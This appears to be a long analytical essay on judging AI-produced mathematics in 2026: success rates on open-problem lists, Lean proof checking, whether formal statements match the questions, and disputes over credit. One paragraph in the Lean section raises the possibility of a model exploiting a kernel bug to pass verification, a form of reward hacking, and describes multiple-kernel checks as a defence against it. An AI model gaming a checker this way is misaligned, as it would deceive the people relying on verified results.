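This design makes failures hard to interpret, because some problems have no solution of the required kind. The checking programs can verify an object with the required properties, but not a proof that no such object exists. Epoch guesses that 10% to 40% of its problems are unsolvable for this reason. Epoch also removes problems from the test once someone solves them, and it does not publish percentage scores for individual models. The test is better at identifying important successes than at measuring how often a model succeeds. As of July, only OpenAI had bought access to the checking programs, so it could try the problems without outsiders seeing its failures.

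AI later solved one problem that was on the list at its launch in July. The problem amounts to disproving the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, and OpenAI published its model's disproof on 4 December.

In FrontierMath Erdős, Adamczewski and Bloom avoided the problem of impossible questions by letting models prove or disprove each of 68 conjectures in Lean. Bloom chose the most difficult and interesting Erdős problems that were still open in August. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, while four other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, resolved none. At $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate, each solution costs about $10,000.

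This test probably understates the model's mathematical ability, since a model may find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean. The choice of problems also favours failure, because Bloom could include only conjectures that were still open. This excluded the famous ones that AI had already solved, such as the unit distance conjecture. The list therefore has the opposite bias to a developer's announcement, which leaves out the failures.

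Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets. Its total rose to five conjectures, at a cost of more than $220,000. One of the additional three was a question about sets of whole numbers that Erdős had posed in 1931, at the age of 18. The repeated attempts show that success was not evenly spread:

| Conjecture | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Number 74 | 6 of 6 |
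| Number 126 | 4 of 4 |
| Number 1 | 2 of 4 |
| Number 548 | 1 of 3 |
| Number 571 | 1 of 3 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 |

If every attempt in the table had had the same chance of success, about 7%, six successes in a row on a particular conjecture would happen less than once in six million times. Astra could solve two of the conjectures almost every time, and the others rarely or never. A low overall rate therefore doesn't mean that each success was a fluke.

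Academic groups have also reported results from much longer lists. In *Bolzano*, Zámečník, Kripner and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract about 3,800 open questions from research papers and had public OpenAI models attempt them all. They estimate that the models solved 214, or 6%. Most of that total depends partly on an AI's judgement of the answers. For the 420 questions from papers at a leading computer science conference, they counted only the four solutions that they had checked carefully and the papers' authors had confirmed.

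Schmitt and colleagues asked working mathematicians for open problems from their own research and tried 30 of them. Of the 21 answers the mathematicians had reviewed, five were complete solutions, two looked promising, eight made useful partial progress, four made little progress and two answered an easier question than the one asked. The average cost was about $213 per problem. A company could report its own attempts in the same way without revealing anything about how it trained the model.

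The success rates on these lists are hard to compare because the problems were so different:

| Release or test | Problems tried | Solved | Rate | Kind of problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, January | 700 | 5, apparently new | 0.7% | Erdős problems, many of them obscure |
| OpenAI, August | About 500 (rumour) | 10 | 2% | Major problems, stuck for at least a decade |
| FrontierMath Erdős, September | 68 | 2 | 3% | The hardest and most interesting left on Bloom's list |
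| OpenAI, October | About 4,000 | About 234 | 6% | Major problems across mathematics |
| Bolzano, October | About 3,800 | About 214 (mostly estimated) | 6% | Open questions from research papers |

Bolzano's success rate is almost the same as that of OpenAI's October release, but the achievements are not equal. OpenAI's model proved the Unique Games Conjecture, while many of Bolzano's questions came from recent papers and few people had tried them. An attempt count is informative only with a description of the problems, and ideally a list of them.

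### What a low success rate means

The main reply to this view is that solving even a small share of these problems is remarkable. Leech and colleagues call the October rate "insanely impressive". The results included 90 (18%) of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI, so the model did not succeed only on the easiest problems. People admire mathematicians for the problem that made them famous without asking how many others they failed to solve, and most mathematicians would be delighted to solve one in seventeen of the major problems they tried.

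The comparison with people is a little unfair because a mathematician can try only a few hard problems in a lifetime, while a company can try thousands in a few weeks and publish whatever works. But the ability to try so many problems is also a real advantage of AI. If a computer can check the answers, the failures cost money but do little other harm, and users care about the price of each success. Adamczewski and Bloom suggest that $10,000 may be a modest price for solving an important open problem.

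A model's success rate matters far more when nobody can check its answers. A model that is right 6% of the time is very useful to a mathematician with a Lean checker, which accepts the correct proofs and rejects the rest. A doctor who got correct advice 6% of the time, and couldn't tell when it was correct, would be better off without the model. People who treat solved problems as evidence of general capability often have work like the doctor's in mind, so they need to know how often a model fails, even if mathematicians do not.

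Another reply is that the objection does not apply to a problem named in advance, such as the Riemann hypothesis, because everyone can see that no developer has solved it while it stays open. The Millennium Prize Problems are similar because the Clay Mathematics Institute fixed the list in 2000, so no company could have added problems to improve its chances or removed problems to hide its failures. Six of the seven were still open at the start of 2026, and AI has since solved at least two of them and half of a third.

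This is a good answer to the charge that developers choose only the problems that turned out well. It doesn't show how many times a developer tried the named problem or how much it spent, so a success could still have taken an enormous effort that the developer could not afford to repeat. A complete list of the roughly 3,600 problems on which OpenAI's model produced nothing in October would also be useful. Mathematicians could see whether the failures were concentrated in particular fields or in problems that seem to need a new theory, and other developers could try their own models on them.

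## Whether the proofs are correct and prove what was asked

The three views disagree about what the proofs show, but they all assume that the proofs are correct. A false proof would be worth little as evidence of mathematical ability. A correct proof of the wrong statement could be almost as bad, because a small change in wording can make a famous open problem easy. A complete Lean proof nearly removes the first risk, but a human still has to check that the statement proved is the one that was asked.

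### How Lean checks a proof

Several languages let a computer check proofs. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, calls Lean the most popular among mathematicians and uses it mainly because of Mathlib, a large shared library of mathematics that Lean has already checked. A Lean proof has four parts:

1. **Definitions** give the exact meaning of every term, such as "prime" or "zeta function". Many of them come from Mathlib.
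2. **The formal statement** uses those terms to say what the theorem is.
3. **The steps** lead to the statement, each by a rule of logic or an earlier theorem.
4. **The axioms** are the assumptions that the proof accepts without proving them.

A small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. Suppose a proof uses an earlier theorem that the square of an even number is even. The kernel accepts the step from "6 is even" to "6² is even", but it rejects applying the theorem to 7, which is odd.

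Lean can also list the axioms that a theorem depends on. For the Riemann proof, the list has only the three standard axioms that most of Mathlib uses, including the axiom of choice. If someone had added the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom, it would have appeared on this list.

The kernel is software, so it can have bugs. Aaronson notes that past bugs have allowed proofs of 0 = 1, from which anything follows. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how this became more worrying in 2026, when AI models got very good at finding bugs and people began to wonder whether a model might exploit one instead of writing the proof, which would be a form of reward hacking. Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless asked to, but Lean's official manual still puts unreviewed AI proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to mislead, and recommends stricter checks for them.

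The main defence is to run the proof through several kernels, since the same bug is unlikely to be in all of them. In October, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean now comes with four extra kernels. One of these, con-leche, comes with a proof that it can never accept a false theorem, provided that the set theory behind the proof is consistent. Claude wrote both con-leche and this proof, under Breitner's close supervision. Claude also helped to find the Riemann proof, which con-leche later checked, but the result does not depend on Claude's work alone, because the official kernel has checked con-leche's own proof and older kernels also accepted the Riemann proof.

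### Whether the formal statement is the right one

A passing check establishes that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that the statement means what mathematicians were asking. In *Beyond the Library*, Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues (2026) explain that nobody can fully automate the comparison between the formal statement and the original question, because the question is in ordinary language and a program has nothing exact to compare the translation with.

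Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives an example of a faulty translation. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. The post shows a short Lean version that looks right but is about natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. This version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles the statement, but no proof of it could pass Lean's check.

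Mistakes that make the statement easier to prove are therefore more dangerous than those that make it false, which are fairly harmless. If the Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem covered only exponents divisible by 4, it would be true, and an argument Fermat knew in the seventeenth century would prove it. The kernel would accept that proof, and a careless reader might think it proved the whole theorem.

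OpenAI's October result on the zeta function is one of the easier cases to check. It states that the function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues point out that the formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the zeta function, which leaves little room to rig the statement. A reader mainly has to check that the number is 7/8, that the inequality is in the right direction and that no extra condition excludes the difficult cases.

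The statement of the full Riemann hypothesis is even shorter. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces it from Mathlib. In ordinary notation, it says that a complex number *s* has real part 1/2 if

- ζ(*s*) = 0,
- *s* is not −2(*n* + 1) for any natural number *n*, and
- *s* is not 1.

The second condition excludes the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, as mathematicians always have. Starting the natural numbers at 0 is correct here, because *n* + 1 then starts at 1. The third condition excludes the one point where the zeta function has no value. Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one at that point, and the condition keeps it from affecting the statement.

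The release also covers Dirichlet L-functions, the wider family in the generalised hypothesis, for which it uses its own formal statements. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* tests these statements by removing one clause at a time. Two of them would be false without a strict inequality that excludes genuine zeros, some of which have real part 0.

How much a person has to read depends mostly on how many of the terms are already in Mathlib. It has little to do with the length of the proof:

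| Formal statement | What a reader has to check |
|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | One short definition, already in Mathlib |
| Zero-free strip for the zeta function | Nine lines |
| All the statements in the Riemann release | Just over twenty lines |
| Classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 lines of definitions |
| Hodge conjecture (statement only, no proof) | Over 10,000 lines |

The last two figures come from Xena. The classification lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and the AI company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of it. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list, and thought the best evidence that the theorem was stated correctly was that Axiom's system had proved it. The proof is good evidence against some mistakes in the definitions.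 If one definition described the wrong group, a real group would be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. But if a definition were so loose that it let in extra groups, the theorem would be easier to prove.

Soltani Moakhar and colleagues reduce this risk by testing each new definition before they use it. Their system tries to prove well-known facts about the defined object, much as programmers test each part of a program separately. An AI model also translates the Lean statement back into English without seeing the original, so that another model can compare the translation with the original. They still had human experts read the results.

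### From school algebra to 17 million lines

The Jacobian result is a formula, so a reader can check without Lean that its determinant is constant and that it sends different points to the same place. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, reports that three points share a destination. Two of them are (1, −1, 5) and (0, 2, −16), which both go to (0, 2, 0), and the third is (−1, 2, 8). For that point *xy* = −2, so 1 + *xy* = −1 and 4 + 3*xy* = −2. The three output coordinates are

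- (−1)³ × 8 + 2² × (−1) × (−2) = −8 + 8 = 0
- 2 + 3 × (−1) × (−1)² × 8 + 3 × (−1) × 2² × (−2) = 2 − 24 + 24 = 2
- 2 × (−1) − 3 × (−1)² × 2 − (−1)³ × 8 = −2 − 6 + 8 = 0

The determinant takes longer to check. It combines the nine rates of change of the three outputs with respect to *x*, *y* and *z*, and every term except −2 cancels when the expression is multiplied out. A patient student can do this on paper, and ordinary algebra software does it almost instantly. Buzzard told Roytburg that somebody had already checked the result in Lean by the time he woke up the next morning.

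The unit distance proof is a general argument about infinitely many arrangements, so nobody can check it by substituting numbers. One formalization of it has 14,831 lines and takes two earlier theorems as given. This is common practice. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, who formalized two OpenAI papers, compare it to peer review, in which referees check the argument but don't usually prove every cited result again. The check therefore depends on the cited theorems being correct and correctly stated in Lean. Soon afterwards, on 26 June, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced that he had guided one of the company's models to a complete formalization that assumed only the usual axioms.

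Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof came with a four-page note instead of a paper, and that people announce proofs of the hypothesis every year, nearly all of them wrong. Experts usually need months to check a major result. This time, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the statement and the proof a day after the release, using four questions that Xena had published the week before:

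1. *Is the formal statement right?* It is Mathlib's own, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it carefully.
2. *Does the code compile?* Dozens of people compiled it and got the same raw proof file.
3. *Does the code prove that statement?* Volunteers wrote a separate file that contains the statement and imports only Mathlib. Two programs confirmed that the theorem in the release matches it exactly.
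4. *Is the proof valid?* Several kernels, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

The third question matters because a large body of code could contain a different, easier statement under the same name. Sutherland also confirmed that the copy of Mathlib behind the proof was byte-for-byte identical to the official one. The kernels worked from an export of the raw proof, about 62 gigabytes in size, so malicious code in the original files could not have interfered.

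A few of these runs hit limitations of the checkers, but no kernel found an error. Older versions of con-leche and its sister program con-ron gave no verdict on the proof because they didn't support one construction in it. The newer con-leche checked the whole proof in just over three minutes. Another kernel, lean4lean, ran out of its allotted steps on 5 of the 175,187 files, and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit.

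The claim that anyone can check the proof assumes access to a large computer. The fastest check needs about 50 gigabytes of memory, and compiling the original code can take far more. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory and the company had to lend him one with 500 gigabytes. Most people will rely on others to run the checks, but they can choose from dozens of volunteers with no stake in Anthropic's success.

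OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists is also computer-checked, but it is harder than with the Riemann proof to tell whether the formal statement matches the question. The Riemann hypothesis is about a function that every number theorist knows. Showing that a quantum field theory "exists" means constructing a mathematical object with a long list of properties that physicists expect, and a reader needs to know both mathematics and physics to judge whether a formal definition captures them. Expert opinion therefore adds more here. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November.

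Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI released separate Lean-verified proofs for VP versus VNP within hours of each other. The second proof adds little confidence that the steps of the first are valid, because Lean had already checked them. It adds more confidence that the formal statement matches the original problem, if the companies wrote their statements independently, because both would have had to misstate it.

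### The October release

Most of the results that OpenAI released on 6 October had no complete Lean proof; Leech and colleagues put the share with one at 42%. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes the company's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". OpenAI withdrew three papers the day after the release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated the argument in one of them, and that the other two depended on it. By 10 October, Leech and colleagues had counted 14 other proofs that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research at this level.

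By 12 November, according to Xena, about 45% of the papers had some Lean code and the number of retractions was still three. None of the three retracted papers had come with Lean code. But the code doesn't always prove a paper's main theorem. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, or 13%, it doesn't even state the main theorem. One paper, for example, proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had never claimed that the code always covered the main result, and Xena's author suspects that the company published before it had finished some of the formalizations.

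For many of the other papers, nobody had yet worked through all four questions. The author had no reason to expect failures and thought people just hadn't got round to it.

On 20 November, Aaronson observed that nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one had been wrong. We would expect this if Lean works, but the comparison isn't entirely fair, because OpenAI may have formalized the simpler proofs first. Of the roughly 400 papers without Lean code, three have been withdrawn. That is less than 1%, but more may be wrong, since few people can have read hundreds of long papers in a few weeks. Papers by humans also have undiscovered errors. When Soltani Moakhar and colleagues formalized five papers from a leading computer science conference, they found a gap in one of the published proofs.

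Further errors would matter a lot to anyone who relies on a particular result, but they would hardly change the overall success rate. If 58% of the roughly 234 full solutions have no complete Lean proof, and one in ten of those is wrong, the total would fall by about 14 and the success rate on the 4,000 problems would fall from 5.9% to 5.5%.

### Proofs that nobody understands

De Toffoli and Duede object that correctness is not enough. In their view, a proof is special because it gives people a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, since each reader can in principle go through the argument alone. That works only if people can understand the argument and share it, and nobody can do this with 17 million lines of Lean. People who believe the Riemann hypothesis because of this proof are trusting programs, and usually also the people who ran them.

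This is true, but it is a different kind of trust from believing an expert. A sceptic with a large enough computer can repeat the check without trusting Alpöge or Anthropic, and can even write a new kernel to do it. Very long human proofs already require a lot of trust, because few mathematicians have read them in full. If the aim is only to know that a theorem is true, several independent kernels are more reliable than a few referees.

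The objection is stronger when it concerns insight. Buzzard gave Roytburg the example of somebody claiming that 131 × 137 is four million. Buzzard can reject this without a calculator because he knows that the product of two odd numbers can't be even. A calculator would also show that the answer is wrong, but it wouldn't give him a reason that applies to other numbers. The kernels are roughly similar in the case of the Riemann hypothesis, since they can check whether a proof is correct but don't provide an insight that could be used on other problems.

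A short proof can lack insight too. Anyone can follow every step in checking that the Jacobian counterexample works, but the check does not explain why such a map exists or how someone might have thought of it. Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the problem, told Roytburg that "it would be nice to be able to tell a story" about it.

This is a real loss for mathematics, though not a total one. As Yates points out, mathematicians have proved hundreds of theorems that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true", and all of them now hold without that condition, whether or not anyone understands the proof. But mathematicians also hope the solution to a great problem will give them ideas for solving others, and they can't use the ideas in Lean code until someone works out what they are.

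The objection is much weaker as an argument about the model, because the proof was just as hard to find whether or not anyone understands it. But the release gives no evidence that the model can explain what it found. Doctors, engineers and lawyers routinely have to explain their conclusions, and a model could be very good at writing proofs that pass a kernel's checks without being good at explaining them.

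## How much of the work was the model's own

A correct proof can still be weak evidence about a model if the main idea came from somewhere else. Someone who reads only the proof can't tell whether the model worked the idea out, took it from an old paper or got it from the person writing the prompts.

Suppose an inventive model would solve a certain problem 50% of the time from the bare statement alone, while a merely competent model would solve it 5% of the time. A solution then has a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of the inventive model. If someone gives both models the key idea, their chances might rise to 90% and 60%. The ratio then falls to 1.5, even though the finished proof may be identical.

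A model can get four kinds of help, and each weakens a different inference:

- People choose the problem. If recent work has brought it within reach, solving it is weaker evidence of how the model would do on other problems.
- People may guide the model as it works, which makes the result weaker evidence that it can do research alone.
- Earlier papers may contain the main ideas, which makes the result weaker evidence that the model can invent new ones.
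- The developer may spend a huge amount on computing. The model still found the proof, but this is weaker evidence of what it can do on an ordinary budget.

### Ideas from earlier papers

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". AIChief's *OpenAI Declares 80-Year Math Problem Conquered* reports that the post also mentioned progress on 11 others. The solutions were already in the literature. Thomas Bloom, whose website listed the problems as open, explained that "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found papers he had missed. The post caused a backlash, eWeek reports, and is no longer online.

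Finding a forgotten paper is useful, and Google's Gemini later found existing solutions to eight of the Erdős problems it was given. But the earlier paper in such cases contains the whole solution, so finding it is evidence that the model can search and understand the literature, not that it can prove anything new. Lean would not have caught the mistake of treating an old proof as new, because it checks only whether a proof is correct.

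The complaints about OpenAI's ten August results were subtler, because those results were new. OpenAI had said they solved problems that had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". According to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, two of the most exciting results relied on other people's recent work.

One of the two results improves the best estimate of how tightly balls can be packed in spaces with 1,000 or more dimensions. Its proof depends on an argument that Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator published in 2016, but OpenAI's paper presented the argument as its own. Miller said the company was deliberately disregarding earlier work, and that this pointed to research misconduct.

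The other is the proof that non-sofic groups exist. Its key step combines ideas from two papers published in 2016 and 2019. Francesco Fournier-Facio, who studies groups at Cambridge, argued from these papers that people had not reached a stalemate on the problem. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit the ideas in their paper, and blamed the company's "big PR machine" for the exaggeration. OpenAI corrected its announcement and told the magazine that it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper.

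Whether OpenAI behaved badly depends partly on whether it left out the credit deliberately. That is a separate question from how inventive Astra was, which depends on whether Astra learned Miller's argument from his paper or worked it out again itself. Outsiders can't tell from the proof which it did, but a model trained on much of the published literature could easily have seen a ten-year-old paper, so it is safer to assume that Astra didn't invent the argument.

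Astra still deserves some credit for the non-sofic groups. Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, called the argument "creative and at the same time elementary". Nobody had combined the two papers in the seven years since the second one appeared, although any group theorist could have.

### The Navier–Stokes effort

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof had all four kinds of help. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the proof's method to Diego Córdoba, a mathematician in Madrid, and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa. After a breakthrough in 2013, most researchers looked for breakdowns by simulating fluids on a computer and proving that the simulation's errors were small enough. In a 2021 dissertation, Martínez-Zoroa developed a way to look for breakdowns without computers.

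The method builds a flow out of infinitely many layers. Each layer is a well-behaved solution of the equations, but their combination breaks down. An external force drives the fluid, as a propeller would. By 2023, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had made this work for a version of the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. The force for each layer was smooth, but the total force was not, and the Millennium problem requires a smooth force. The remaining task was to build a similar layered flow with a smooth total force. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

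The external force makes the problem easier, because whoever constructs the flow can also design the force. The official rules allow this, so the proof does solve the Millennium problem. In mid-September, however, Aaronson noted that the case with no external force was still unresolved. OpenAI had assigned some of the agents versions of the problem that included a force, so those agents didn't have to work out that a force was worth trying.

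The staff's guidance was mostly organisational. OpenAI says it also set the agents some easier problems, including whether the Euler equations can break down without any external force. Once the agents had solved that one, staff added the solution to the prompts of those working on Navier–Stokes. Staff also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful insights from each group, and the group that found the proof received follow-up prompts based on these insights. Partway through, staff switched the agents to a version of the model that had been trained further. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said that nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics, so they could not have contributed meaningfully to the mathematics. If so, the mathematical ideas came either from the agents or from what they had read. The agents could search a stored copy of the internet, where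 they could have found Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers.

If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have put in 880,000 hours, or about a century of continuous work. OpenAI executives put the cost of the computing in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Using the public prices for GPT-6 Astra, Willison calculated $15 million for all 300 billion tokens that the agents wrote on every problem they tried. Aaronson gave about the same amount as a minimum. At the same prices, the 130 billion tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost about $6.5 million, which fits the executives' description.

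Adding agents helps only if some produce good ideas and others can identify and build on them, so this much computing could not have made up for a model with no mathematical ability. But the result shows what a company can achieve by spending millions of dollars on one problem, which is very different from what a customer can expect from the same model.

The less famous Euler result may be better evidence of the model's own inventiveness. Nearly 100 agents found it in about 50 hours, less than 1% of the agent-hours that Navier–Stokes could have taken. The result is for flows with no external force, so Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's earlier results for forced flows had not come close to settling the question.

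### The dispute with Buckmaster and Alpöge

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working towards the same goal for most of a year with Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. Buckmaster described it as a personal collaboration that involved neither employer. They started from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method and relied heavily on Claude and Codex. On 15 August they found a breakdown of the Euler equations with a smooth force. They published it late on 7 September, sooner than they had wanted, and OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof about 12 hours later. OpenAI had started work on its proof on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that turned out to be about Buckmaster and Alpöge's work.

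Bubeck had told Alpöge in a message that the model produced the proof "with very little human input". Buckmaster says this was untrue, because a whole team had worked on the problem and tried several approaches. The two partly differ in what they count as human input. Bubeck could be right that nobody at OpenAI supplied the mathematics, even if Buckmaster is right that people made many decisions about which questions to pursue and what to tell the agents.

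They also disagree about what OpenAI offered. TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* gives both accounts and notes that no independent process has tested them. Buckmaster says Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge removed as an author. He also says Bubeck threatened him by asking why he would ruin his own career. Bubeck says he never asked to take Alpöge's name off Alpöge's own work. He says they were discussing whether Buckmaster should be lead author of a rewritten version of OpenAI's proof, and he thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of that version. He apologised for the remark about Buckmaster's career. OpenAI acknowledges that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first to solve the Euler problem with an external force.

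The most important question for judging the model is whether OpenAI trained it on the pair's work. The pair had been putting their drafts into Codex throughout the project. Buckmaster says he asked whether the model had been trained on these sessions or had access to them. OpenAI told him the model did not look up user data, but he got no answer about training.

OpenAI later said that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the work before its release. It also said it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but considered this unlikely. Smithsonian Magazine quotes a firmer denial that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could have influenced the system, even through training. Those two months would include the August breakthrough, but the denial is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's more cautious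 statement.

OpenAI began training the model on 28 August, 13 days after the pair solved the Euler problem, so their drafts existed early enough to be used in training, but the timing isn't evidence that OpenAI used them. TNW suggests that it would help to know which products and plans the pair used, whether OpenAI could train on data from those plans, and what the agents' logs contain.

The drafts did not contain a solution to the full problem. Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved the Euler equations and had an unverified proof for an easier version of Navier–Stokes. Even if the model learned from the drafts, it still had to extend the method to a fluid with ordinary viscosity, which it did in less than a week. If it learned nothing from the drafts, it also worked out how to keep the force smooth, starting from published work. That step had taken Buckmaster and Alpöge most of a year, even with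 AI help, so how inventive the model looks depends heavily on whether it learned from the drafts.

### Alpöge's account of the Riemann proof

A person and a model collaborated much more closely on the Riemann proof. Mowshowitz quotes a letter in which Alpöge describes what he and Claude each contributed. In the letter's timeline, OpenAI announced a related result on 6 October, and Alpöge and Claude had a proof of the generalised hypothesis by 16 November. A rival company's model may therefore have provided one of the starting points.

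Mathematicians have long had a proof of a similar hypothesis for function fields, number systems in which polynomials play the role of whole numbers. One version of the proof, by Sergei Stepanov, uses a function with repeated zeros; the number of times a zero repeats is called its multiplicity. A polynomial has a repeated zero wherever both it and its derivative are zero, but this test has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers, because nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number.

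Alpöge planned to combine two very different ideas that had worked together in a simplified setting. He says he guided the work to the corresponding situation for the Riemann hypothesis, and that Claude then began to leave him in awe. Their ideas led them to consider a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another, with each lift imitating one unit of multiplicity. Claude proposed a chain of √*X* lifts for a sum over the primes up to *X*, so a sum up to a million would need a thousand lifts. Alpöge expected this proposal alone to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and says Claude made tens of similar suggestions.

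By this account, an accomplished number theorist set the direction and Claude had many of the later ideas. Few people could have given it the same guidance. If we measured the proof by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it, as Gowers proposed for the unit distance problem, Alpöge would have supplied some of the first and most valuable of those hints. The proof is therefore very strong evidence that Claude can do original mathematics when working with an expert, but weaker evidence that it could have proved the Riemann hypothesis alone.

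The account is limited as evidence because Alpöge works for Anthropic, which benefits if people are impressed by Claude, and because he wrote it in great excitement. But mathematicians usually have good reason to emphasise their own part in a famous proof, and he gave much of the credit away.

Other people can at least trace how much of the proof came from earlier literature. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page working guide that lists the published results the Lean code uses. Claude, Codex and Gemini helped write the guide. It is incomplete, since it reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen statements that it doesn't fully prove, but this kind of work could eventually separate the proof's new ideas from the old ones.

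Claude had much less mathematical guidance on its earlier result about the zeros of the zeta function. The staff member who set the task mostly sent encouragement, such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself". Anthropic says that Alpöge and Ralph Furman, another of its mathematicians, examined the work to understand the new results after Claude had written them up. The ideas may have been Claude's, but the encouragement seems to have helped it overcome its initial doubt that it could make progress and keep working.

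### What mathematicians asked companies to disclose

Mathematicians began objecting to how companies presented such results before most of the famous ones appeared. On 2 June, Alper, Barany and colleagues (2026) warned in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* that models trained on published work often fail to cite the people whose ideas they use. They also objected to companies announcing results in press releases and blog posts, which can exaggerate the AI's role and undervalue the human work behind it. In their view, this misleadingly treats specific mathematical tasks as measures of a commercial product's general reasoning. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration, and more than 2,600 people signed it.

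The declaration also holds that credit should go only to humans. This makes sense as a rule about authorship, since an author has to take responsibility for errors and a model can't. But the rule doesn't establish which ideas came from the model, and people who apply it too broadly could underrate what models can do. The declaration's request that mathematicians disclose how they used AI is more helpful for identifying the model's ideas. Support was not universal. The European Mathematical Society's statement, *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), acknowledged a wide range of views, including among the society's own leaders.

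The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) made more specific requests in September. OpenAI had approached some mathematicians about an external advisory board, but they set up an independent group instead. Its nine members include Timothy Gowers, Melanie Matchett Wood and the physicist Edward Witten. AGMAI states that members accept no payment for the work. Hairer (2026) adds in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that members have signed nothing that limits what they can say publicly, apart from ordinary confidentiality requirements.

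AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) draws on more than 600 replies from mathematicians. It begins by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. For companies that do so anyway, several of its recommendations would help outsiders to measure each kind of help:

| Kind of help | What AGMAI asks companies to publish |
|---|---|
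| Choice of problem | How they came to use AI on it, and for large releases how they chose the problems and how many similar ones the model failed to solve |
| Human guidance | The prompts and a summary of the model's written reasoning |
| Earlier papers | Citations for related ideas, even if the model found them independently |
| Computation | The name of the model, the time taken and the estimated cost |

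The citation rule requires a company to search the literature for earlier versions of an idea, so the company can't excuse a missing citation by saying that the model rediscovered the idea. If OpenAI had followed this rule in August, readers would have known about Miller's 2016 argument from the start.

OpenAI followed some of this advice when it released its October results a week later. It published statistics on attempted problems and the average amount of computing used, but only ten summaries of the model's reasoning. AGMAI had asked companies to use a repository that no AI company controls. OpenAI instead used its own page on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and said it was still exploring alternatives run by mathematicians. It also promised better citations in future releases. These are improvements, but readers still lack a reliable account of which ideas in most of the October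 results came from earlier papers.

### Human mathematicians also build on others

The best reply to these complaints is that almost no mathematician works without help. Buckmaster and Alpöge credited Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with the basic idea behind their own results, and Buckmaster thought that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Nobody concluded that Buckmaster and Alpöge had achieved nothing. It would be unfair to treat reliance on earlier work as normal for human researchers but disqualifying for a model.

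A fairer test is whether other people with the same papers had taken the next step. The proof that non-sofic groups exist seems to do well on this test, because its two main sources had been public for years without anyone taking that step. The Navier–Stokes case is less clear, because Buckmaster and Alpöge were close behind and might soon have reached the same result.

Models have also read far more than any person, which gives them an advantage in finding ideas that fit together. This is a real ability, and it could be valuable wherever findings are scattered across a large literature, as they are in medicine. It would be less useful in work that depends on knowledge that has never been written down.

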